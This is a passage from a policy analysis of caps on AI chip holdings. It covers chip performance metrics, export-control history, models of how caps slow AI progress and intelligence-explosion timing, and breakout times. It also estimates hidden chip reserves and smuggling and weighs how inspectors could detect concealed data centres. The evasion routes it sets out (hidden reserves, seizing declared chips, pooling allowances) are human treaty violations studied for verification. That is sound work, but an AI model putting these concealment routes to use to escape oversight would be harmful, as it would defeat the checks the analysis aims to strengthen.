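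A company under a fixed TPP cap would probably gain more slowly than that. About three-fifths of the world's stock is less than a year old, and a capped company would have to replace that share of its fleet to keep up. Epoch AI also expects the growth in agent capacity to slow. Still, the finding suggests that a TPP cap would limit training runs much more effectively than the number of agents a company can run. This is a serious weakness for anyone whose main fear is a large population of AI agents doing AI research.

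### Which chips count

The MIRI draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI, adds other hardware that people can effectively repurpose, and leaves the details to an annex. A cap would need a more exact definition, because anyone could own an unlimited number of the chips it left out.

The existing definition in US export law would work badly for a holdings cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if they also have a "performance density" of 5.92 or more. Performance density is roughly TPP per square millimetre of silicon, and the density test covers small, fast chips that a buyer could combine. A second category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just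 outside both categories. A cap that used these thresholds would allow an unlimited number of H20s, instead of 669,000. A holdings cap can use a much lower entry threshold, because a weak chip adds little to its owner's total.

Gaming and desktop GPUs are the hardest case. The US rules exclude chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, unless the TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,300, a third of an H100's, so roughly 300,000 of them would equal the cap in the example. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and ordinary processors out of their analysis and say that more research is needed on whether such chips could be used to break an agreement. Counting every gaming card would mean registering millions of households. A more practical rule might count the cards only when one holder has more than some minimum number, which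 would exempt gamers but cover companies that hold them in bulk.

Chips also come inside other products. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised US controls, added special paragraphs to nine existing product categories to cover goods that contain controlled chips. A holdings cap could likewise count powerful chips installed in other products. It would probably need an exemption for products such as cars, with a check that nobody buys them in bulk to remove the processors.

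Unfinished chips are a more likely route for evasion. A bare die cannot run anything until a packaging firm connects it to memory and power, so its owner could argue that its TPP is zero. The US rules address this by presuming that an advanced logic die will become a controlled data-centre chip. The factory or packaging firm can rebut the presumption with, for example, a statement from an approved designer or evidence that the finished chip will have fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The factory can estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process fits into a square millimetre. This tends to overestimate the count, so a die that passes is almost certainly below the threshold. A similar presumption in a cap would let inspectors count dies before they know exactly what the finished chips will do.

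Memory stacks have no TPP because they do no arithmetic, but an owner with a stockpile of them could quickly turn hidden dies into finished chips. Export law controls the stacks in a separate paragraph. A cap could require owners to declare stacks not yet built into chips without adding them to the performance total, since counting them again inside finished chips would complicate the sum.

### One score or several

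A cap could close the H20 loophole with a second ceiling on memory bandwidth, or by combining TPP and bandwidth into one index. Suppose the second ceiling is 335,000 TB/s, the bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. The alternative index gives each chip the average of its TPP and its bandwidth, each divided by the H100's. An H20 would then score (0.15 + 1.19) / 2 = 0.67. The number of chips allowed under each rule would be:

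| Rule | H100 | B200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| TPP total | 100,000 | 44,000 | 669,000 |
| Separate ceilings on TPP and bandwidth | 100,000 | 41,900 | 83,800 |
| Index with equal weights | 100,000 | 42,900 | 148,900 |

Separate ceilings are stricter, because an owner cannot offset excess bandwidth with low arithmetic performance. The owner of the mixed fleet described above would have to give up about a third of the fleet to meet the index limit, but half its bandwidth to meet separate ceilings. But a company with only H20s would reach the bandwidth ceiling with 12,500 H100-equivalents of arithmetic. China would probably see this as unfair, since its companies have had to rely on such chips. Doubling the bandwidth ceiling would ease the problem and still keep the H20 fleet to a quarter of the size that TPP alone allows.

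An index gives each owner one number to report, but somebody has to choose the weights. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agent workloads vary widely in how much arithmetic they need relative to memory bandwidth and capacity, so weights that suit one workload will be wrong for another. Researchers at Edinburgh and Imperial College London abandoned a single ranking in EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI hardware, writing that "there is no single winner to crown." Governments would also bargain over the weights, each preferring those that give its own chips a low score.

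Bandwidth is also hard to define. Most AI chips keep the model in separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory, but some keep it in memory on the chip itself. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the Groq LPU, which has no high-bandwidth memory and moves data at 150 TB/s. A ceiling that covered only memory stacks would let a company own any number of LPUs, while one that covered all memory would allow only about 2,200, even though on-chip memory holds far less data than the stacks do. According to SemiAnalysis' *Ultra High Interactivity on NVIDIA*, GPUs also fall far short of their rated bandwidth when they produce tokens at very high speed, because of delays in starting and coordinating each step.

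Memory capacity would be a poor substitute because performance can rise much faster than capacity. Writing for Nvidia, Elmeleegy (2026) says in *More Performance From Every Byte* that memory per chip rose only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin, the company's next platform, while agent output per dollar rose by up to 30 times. The output figure is a vendor's best case and partly reflects price.

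Separate ceilings on TPP and bandwidth seem the better choice despite these problems, but exceeding either one should be enough to violate the cap. The first US chip controls, issued in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it exceeded both a threshold for arithmetic speed and a threshold for the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links, left the arithmetic speed unchanged and sold the resulting A800 and H800 in China. The government dropped the link criterion a year later.

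Officials can classify chips by two scores. A US tariff text reproduced by the customs broker GOMSA (2026) specifies chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. Nvidia's H200 fits that description. The H100 has the same TPP but too little bandwidth, so TPP alone could not have distinguished the two.

### Revising the unit

Any performance score will become outdated as chip designs change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains how governments replaced an earlier one. For more than a decade, export-control officials had rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", which included operations on short numbers. Cheap processors had come to do these operations quickly for video and sound, so the measure overstated their scientific computing power by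 up to a factor of two. It also failed to single out the specialised supercomputers that worried governments most.

Officials considered counting processors, or adding memory and link bandwidth to the formula. They rejected these options because the terms were hard to define and manufacturers would have had to disclose more proprietary data. The formula they chose counted only 64-bit arithmetic and gave the specialised machines three times the weight of others. This suited the simulations of the time, but it would be nearly useless for AI, which runs mostly on the shorter number formats that the reform removed from the formula.

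The change was also slow. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, and US departments did their assessment in 2004. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states (40 at the time) that coordinate export controls, agreed to the new formula in December 2005, and the United States issued its rule in April 2006. The process took two years from assessment to rule, and in that time the world's AI computing power would grow nearly sevenfold at its recent rate. The United States, acting alone, replaced its 2022 chip criteria in about a year.

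A holdings cap would need a technical body that can act faster, and the MIRI draft provides for limits to change over time. Having the body score each new chip before it goes on sale would be fairly uncontroversial. Rescoring chips that people already own is harder. If the body raised the H20's score from 0.15 to 0.67 H100-equivalents, the total for the company with the mixed fleet would rise from 97,700 to about 150,000 without it buying anything. Owners would want notice, and perhaps a rule that new scores apply first to new purchases, but a long delay would give them time to stock up on chips that the old formula undervalues.

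Regulators can schedule some changes to a limit in advance. The American presumption about unfinished dies, for example, has a transistor limit for chips without high-bandwidth memory that rises from 35 billion for exports in 2027 to 40 billion for exports from 2029. A schedule like this avoids a new negotiation every year, but it only works for predictable trends. Regulators writing a cap in 2022 would have had little reason to plan for the H20, which Nvidia designed in response to the 2023 rules.

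## Models of how far a cap would slow AI development

A company can improve its models by using more chips or by finding better algorithms, and a holdings cap directly limits only the chips. Researchers combine the two as "effective compute", which is the FLOP of a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Efficiency here includes the quality of the training data. If a new method gets the same result with half the FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP with the new method is equivalent to one of 2 × 10^26 FLOP with the old one.

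A cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers test their ideas by training experimental models on chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for this:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour, a company with a tenth of the research compute would progress about 2.8 times more slowly. But labour now includes AI agents, which also run on chips. If agents did all the research and their number also fell to a tenth, progress would be ten times slower. The slowdown for a real company would be somewhere between these two figures.

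The main point of dispute is that the formula sets no upper limit on what extra labour can achieve with a fixed stock of chips. Many people worry about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build ever better successors. If experiments are a hard bottleneck, freezing the stock of chips would stop this loop. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance the bottleneck would matter only in the late stages. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, points out that extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a compute bottleneck. That rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but Davidson still finds it plausible that chips will become the constraint later. Forethought estimates a chance of about 60% that software improvements alone will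 compress more than three years of progress into less than one. A cap that left today's chips in place would not prevent such an explosion.

A model based on past trends is more encouraging for supporters of a cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models "time horizon", the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In this model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of time horizon, because compute drives algorithmic progress too. In a test on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizon rose with training compute in the same way. The test supports the link between training compute and ability, but provides little evidence on whether algorithmic progress would slow as well. The paper's data on OpenAI's compute spending is also limited to 2018 to 2025, when people still did most of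 the research.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on capabilities research. Such research includes training better models, running experiments, generating data and using AI agents for any of these. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this limit, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

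The estimate depends on companies obeying the limit from the start and on auditors being able to tell capabilities research from other work. Larsen and Dean admit that the line is hard to draw. They count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also helps safety, and they weight chip-hours by chip quality. The 15% limit is looser than the one in an earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Its modellers assumed that the safety research would unintentionally help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, and that the limits would start once AI had fully automated software engineering.

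Tadepalli's formula gives a rough check on the one-year figure. Larsen and Dean's example company starts with 66% of its compute going to capabilities, so a 15% limit would cut that compute by a factor of 4.4. If labour stayed the same, software progress would run at about half speed, and an explosion otherwise a year away would take two years. If AI agents did all the research, progress would be 4.4 times slower, and an explosion otherwise three and a half months away would also be delayed by about a year. A one-year delay is plausible, but it depends heavily on how close the explosion is and how much of the research AI already does.

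Larsen and Dean would limit how a company uses its chips but not how many it holds, so it could keep buying them. If its fleet grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, like the world's stock, then after about 19 months 15% of the fleet would provide as much compute as the company originally used for research. A fixed cap on holdings would prevent this.

### Getting the same effect from a holdings cap

A holdings cap has the opposite weakness, because the owner decides what the remaining chips do. Suppose the example company has 100 units of compute, with 66 going to capabilities, 7 idle and the rest serving customers, running safeguards and doing safety research. A cap of 71 units would take away 29% of its chips but might not slow its capabilities research at all. The company could stop all its other work, leave 5 units idle as spares and keep all 66 on capabilities.

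The table shows how small the fleet would have to be to bring capabilities research down to 15 units.

| | Before any limit | 15% limit on use | Holdings cap, same division of work | Holdings cap, all working chips moved to research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 100 | 100 | 23 | 16 |
| Capabilities research | 66 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Everything else, including idle chips | 34 | 85 | 8 | 1 |

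To match the limit on use, a holdings cap would have to remove 77% to 84% of the company's chips. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since a company that abandoned its customers would lose the revenue that pays for its research. But a company that expected to build a far more capable model within a year might find investors willing to cover the loss. Epoch AI describes a milder version of this shift, in which a developer whose total stock grew more slowly might still keep enlarging its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips.

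Besides counting rented chips, the cap would need a rule on research bought from others. The AI Futures Project warns that a company could have an outside firm generate training data for it. This workaround would also work under a holdings cap if the outside firm had spare capacity.

A holdings cap is in one respect easier to enforce than a limit on the resources used for AI development. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) argues that limits of the latter kind seem fairly easy to game. They require an auditor to decide whether each job counts as research, whereas an inspector checking a holdings cap only has to find the chips and add up their scores. However, a holdings cap requires a much deeper cut in computing power.

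A looser cap could be combined with some rules on use. For example, in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider requiring companies to do AI research only with models that are some months old. They expect a limit on research compute to slow progress immediately and the age rule to have more effect in the long term, so they would ideally use both.

### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

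Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates a gain of about 3.5 times a year, slightly above the threefold figure underlying the MIRI draft.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains directly by training small models with published methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so their combined gain was about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year. This is probably too low for leading developers, because the experiments covered only public methods and only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. None of the runs exceeded 10^19 FLOP, and Patel and Han think the main value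 of better designs was to make much larger runs possible. A company that could not enlarge its cluster would benefit less from better designs.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency, but explains that such figures may not apply to a fixed stock of chips because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In his hypothetical example, a company uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have needed 10^26 with last year's methods, a gain of 3.3 times. If the company had stayed at last year's 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would only have matched a run of 2.5 × 10^25 with the old ones, a gain of 2.5 times. Davidson expects the real difference to be small, since companies probably measure their progress every few months.

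The next table applies three rates to a fixed stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents. These chips perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP when they run for 90 days at 40% of their rated speed. The rows for later years show how many FLOP today's algorithms would need to get the same result.

| | 1.9 times a year | 3.5 times a year | 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
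| After one year | 5.9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^27 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^28 |
| After three years | 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^29 |
| Chips needed after three years to match today's run | 14,600 | 2,300 | 100 |

If algorithms became 3.5 times more efficient each year, they would make up for a 4.4-fold cut in training hardware in about 14 months. It would probably take longer, because the cap would also slow the experiments needed to improve algorithms. Under Tadepalli's formula, research compute that grows 2.6 times a year speeds up software progress by about 54% a year. A company with a fixed stock of chips would forgo that increase, and after three years its research would be 3.6 times slower than without the cap, given the same labour.

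Recent progress has been unusually fast by at least one measure, pretraining loss, which scores how badly a model predicts unseen text. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, tested on code from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, found that the loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. If better algorithms caused most of this acceleration, a fixed cap would lose its effect sooner than the older estimates imply.

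But the loss figures alone do not show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more chips. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this reading, the company also had spare compute that it could now use for larger runs, and the recent rate of improvement would not last. Pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

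Better methods for training across distant sites could also weaken a corporate cap by letting several companies pool their allowances. If they jointly trained a model with a trillion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, sending a full copy over a 25-gigabit-per-second link would take about 11 minutes. Exchanging copies after every 20-second training step would leave the sites waiting 97% of the time, but exchanging them every four hours would reduce that to about 4%. Pooling would weaken a national cap less, because a national cap already counts all the companies' chips together.

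### What happens when the cap ends

Critics of a temporary limit worry about an "overhang", a store of unused chips or ideas that would let AI jump ahead once the limit ended. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if a rule delays training runs but researchers keep improving algorithms, the improvements pile up and cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. In the meantime, China or others could steal the unused improvements. If gw is right about OpenAI, the fast progress of 2026 was a small example of such a burst.

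Fewer unused ideas would accumulate under a holdings cap than under a ban on training, since companies could use new algorithms on the chips they still had and would have fewer chips for experiments. The number of unused chips would depend on what happened to the excess. If the example company put 84 of its 100 units in a warehouse, it could increase its computing power sixfold as soon as it plugged them back in. If the chips had been destroyed, it would have to buy new ones and wait for delivery. The AI Futures Project fears that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed, and has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction".

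Supporters of a cap can also reply that a jump would, at worst, take AI roughly to where it would have been anyway, after giving the world extra time to prepare. This answers only part of the objection, because a sudden jump leaves less time to test each new model. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume later in a worse position. Raising the cap in steps would reduce the danger, provided the authority lasted long enough to do it.

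The AI Futures Project found that limiting research to a constant percentage of compute delays AI development mostly while AI is still relatively weak. Its modellers would prefer more of the delay to come late in an intelligence explosion, when the risk is higher and AI systems can help more with safety research. A fixed cap on holdings might do somewhat better, because research compute would not grow with the chip fleet.

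### Lost services and the American advantage

The AI Futures Project's plans move chips from research to customers, whereas a holdings cap takes chips away from both. In Larsen and Dean's example of a 20% limit, the share of compute serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Under a holdings cap of 23 units with the same division of work, the compute serving customers would fall from 19 units to about 4. The American think tank IFP objects similarly to a proposed ban on AI data centres, arguing that it would slow AI research but also prevent people from using new computing capacity for other problems. IFP would rather encourage companies to shift resources from the riskiest research to safety work and wider use of AI.

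Taking compute from customers can be worthwhile if it is then used for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, with a limit on how much service customers can lose. If developing AI at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers the chance by no more than one additional percentage point. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about how much safety research helps, but they suggest a weakness in holdings caps, which would reduce service to customers without moving any of the lost compute to safety research.

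A cap would also reduce the United States' advantage over China. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The speedup is smaller than the difference in compute because researchers cannot do all their work in parallel. American developers could therefore limit their research, still keep up with China, and use the remaining chips for safety, security and customers.

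Parrack sees more value in using compute to run AI than in using it to speed up research. With nine times China's compute, the United States could run roughly nine times as many AI workers. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States spent the same amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

This argument supports limits on research but counts against an equal cap on holdings. If both countries were capped at China's present level, the United States would give up eight-ninths of its compute and its entire advantage in running AI. If each gave up half its chips, the United States would keep its nine-to-one lead, but China would have little reason to agree. The United States could also act alone for a while. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

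## Hidden reserves and breakout time: calculations and detection tests

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to reach a prohibited result. Arms controllers use the term mostly for nuclear weapons, where the result is enough material for a bomb. Under a limit on AI chips, the result is usually a finished training run larger than the agreement allows. A violator could use a hidden reserve, meaning chips it holds but never declared. It could also expel the inspectors and seize the chips it did declare, or do both.

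### The breakout formula

The length of the run itself is a simple division:

time = training compute / (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 rated at 990 trillion FLOP/s and running at 40% performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A hundred thousand of them perform 4 × 10^19, so a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 25 million seconds, or 292 days. The table gives the times for other numbers of chips and smaller runs.

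| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 292 days |
| 1,000,000 | under 1 hour | 7 hours | 29 days |

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban training above 10^27 FLOP, and at that threshold a reserve of 10,000 chips is nearly harmless. The MIRI draft's ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in three days. The shortest times in the table are unrealistic because a developer can't spread a small run efficiently over a million chips. All the times halve if the violator trains with 8-bit numbers and double if it reaches only 20% utilisation.

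A violator also has to assemble the cluster, connect it to power, and prepare the data and software. Epoch AI notes that installing delivered chips and bringing them into operation can take weeks or months. Three months of installation would lengthen the 100,000-chip run by less than a third, but it would quadruple the breakout time of a million chips still in crates. Supplying the power is also a large project. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a directory entry on a data centre in Nebraska, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, and a capital cost of $9 billion. A reserve half that size would need over 100 megawatts and, at the same rate, cost more than $4 billion. But other governments can't safely count these delays as extra warning, because a patient violator could finish the preparations before starting the run.

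Seized chips need no such preparation, because they already have buildings, power and fast connections. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, with roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six weeks. But the violator would lose secrecy, because everyone would notice that the inspectors had been expelled.

A country could do part of the training secretly on hidden chips, then finish quickly by adding seized declared chips. Suppose it has declared 900,000 H100-equivalents and hidden another 100,000. If it used only the declared chips, the training run would take 32 days from the day the inspectors left. If it first trained in secret for 200 days on the hidden chips, it would have done 68% of the work. It could then copy the partly trained model to the seized chips and finish on all one million in about nine days. In practice, switching to a larger cluster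 would take some time, but the public part of the breakout would still be far shorter than 32 days.

Whether a given breakout time is long enough depends on how quickly others can detect the run and stop it. If inspectors take 60 days to find a secret run and governments take another 90 to act, they would stop a run on 100,000 chips about halfway to 10^27 FLOP. A run on a million chips would have finished about a month before anyone noticed. The 90 days are a guess. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection, and the verification literature generally covers finding violations in much more depth than ending them.

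One clear advantage of a holdings cap is that it limits how much can be seized. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China regulate AI jointly, would instead restrict research and let the number of monitored chips keep growing. *Additional research for Plan A*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Tom Davidson's criticism that this adds "dry tinder", because if the agreement collapsed, the owners could quickly redirect a huge stock of chips to dangerous research. The post suggests a variant that mainly limits compute and describes it as easier to enforce.

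### Chips without a known owner

One way to estimate how large a hidden reserve could be today is to compare the number of chips that companies are known to own with the number sold. Koopmanschap and Barten did this with the data in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They could assign 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78%, to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to other owners, some of them small companies that Epoch AI knows about and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

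The bound is a judgement and could be too high or too low. Most of the 3.36 million are probably not hidden. The category includes CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips. At that rate, CoreWeave alone could account for about 600,000 H100-equivalents if its chips were all H100s. A government with access to Nvidia's order books could identify many more of these owners than Epoch AI did.

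However, a sales record is weak evidence of where a chip is. Epoch AI's revenue data record delivery to the immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers, and the chips may then pass through several more hands. Even for the 15.7 million chips with a known owner, the sales data don't give an address. When Koopmanschap and Barten looked for addresses, they found that Epoch AI's public catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the total.

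Which chips count as missing also depends on the type of cap. The data does not attribute the 1.12 million chips in China to individual owners. A national cap could still count them against China, but a corporate cap could not count them until someone found out which companies held them.

### What smuggling reveals about missing chips

Chip smuggling gives some direct evidence of how many chips can escape official records. US export controls already give sellers and buyers a strong motive to hide shipments to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

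Isabel Juniewicz, who wrote the report, estimated this figure in two ways. The first was to estimate how many chips had left legitimate trade. Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that disappeared or went to China illegally. Two cases account for about 90% of these chips. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appears to have far fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Juniewicz reduced the total to allow for possible errors in the allegations, then scaled it up by assuming that investigators had uncovered between 10% and 80% of the illegal trade, with a median of 25%. This gave an estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

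The second method starts with the market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. Juniewicz multiplied the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave about 700,000 chips.

The two results agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about the unseen part of the trade. The median detection rate of 25%, for example, draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates were lower, though their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online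 marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Trade statistics add some independent support. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the difference were entirely AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found much less by tracing individual shipments. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Their value is less than half a percent of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures.

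Smuggled chips differ from a hidden reserve because dealers advertise them online, ordinary companies run them, and the Chinese government could find many of them if it wanted to declare them. But an inspector who relied on American sales records would wrongly attribute them to buyers elsewhere. A serious treaty ought to let fewer chips through, since the smuggling took place without on-site inspections or a register of chips. However, the smugglers were mostly private traders trying to make money, and a government that wanted to hide chips would have much greater resources.

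The AI Futures Project estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, begun a year before a deal, could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate, quoted in comments under *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which is large because the world stock in the scenario is far larger by then. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the share of chips that the two governments could locate at 98.5%.

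If 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 were missing, that would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or half of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already moved. A 1.5% gap seems optimistic for an agreement starting now, but less so for one that starts after several years of careful tracking.

According to the same summary, a hidden project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to bring about an intelligence explosion. Yet 300,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 97 days, by the breakout formula. The two figures are compatible because a single large training run is only a small part of the research needed for an intelligence explosion. A reserve that is tolerable if the aim is to prevent superintelligence for ten years may therefore be too large if the aim is to prevent even one large training run.

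### Finding the buildings

If records can't account for every chip, inspectors have to look for places where the missing ones might be running. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, says that large-scale AI development is easier for outsiders to monitor than data or algorithms because it needs so much physical equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that investigators can find most sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, but that detection gets much harder below that size.

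The main clue is cooling. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have cooling towers. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

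Electricity use also makes large data centres easier to find than small ones. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, which probably leaves some out, puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide between 335 and 1,325. Investigators could check that many one by one, along with the smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines that also draw steady power. Above 0.1 megawatts, which is about what 100 H100-equivalents use, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses use a similar amount of electricity.

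The 10-megawatt figure also has some experimental support. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to pick out data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the four was a small university cluster.

Four misses are too few to locate the point where detection fails. The smallest site the program found had more than 10 megawatts and the largest it missed had 3.2, so the results are consistent with a threshold anywhere in between. The success rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter a great deal in a nationwide search. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors would have 5,000 false leads in a country with five million commercial buildings.

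Finding a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a satellite image. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its search, which starts from news, rumours and existing databases, can miss obscure sites. Epoch AI adds that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power. This practical limit of 100 megawatts is ten times Clymer's, and it applies to a country where permits and company filings are public.

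Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on Clymer's analysis alone. They note that the true threshold could also be lower, since intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers and a more determined search might find smaller sites. They consider deliberate concealment the least certain part of their study. They think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

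For a holdings cap, the number of undetected sites matters as well as the size of each. Ten sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents hold the same reserve as one of 100,000, and newer methods for training across distant sites could allow all ten to train a single model.

### Checking records against one another

Because of these difficulties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas a data centre could be almost anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view. If governments tracked every new chip reliably, they would only have to search for hidden chips at the start of an agreement, because nobody could add to a secret reserve afterwards.

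The method works like an audit. Factory records show how many chips were made, and sales records show who bought them. Inspectors then count the chips at the declared sites. A chip is missing if a factory made it but the inspectors can't find it and the authority hasn't seen it destroyed.

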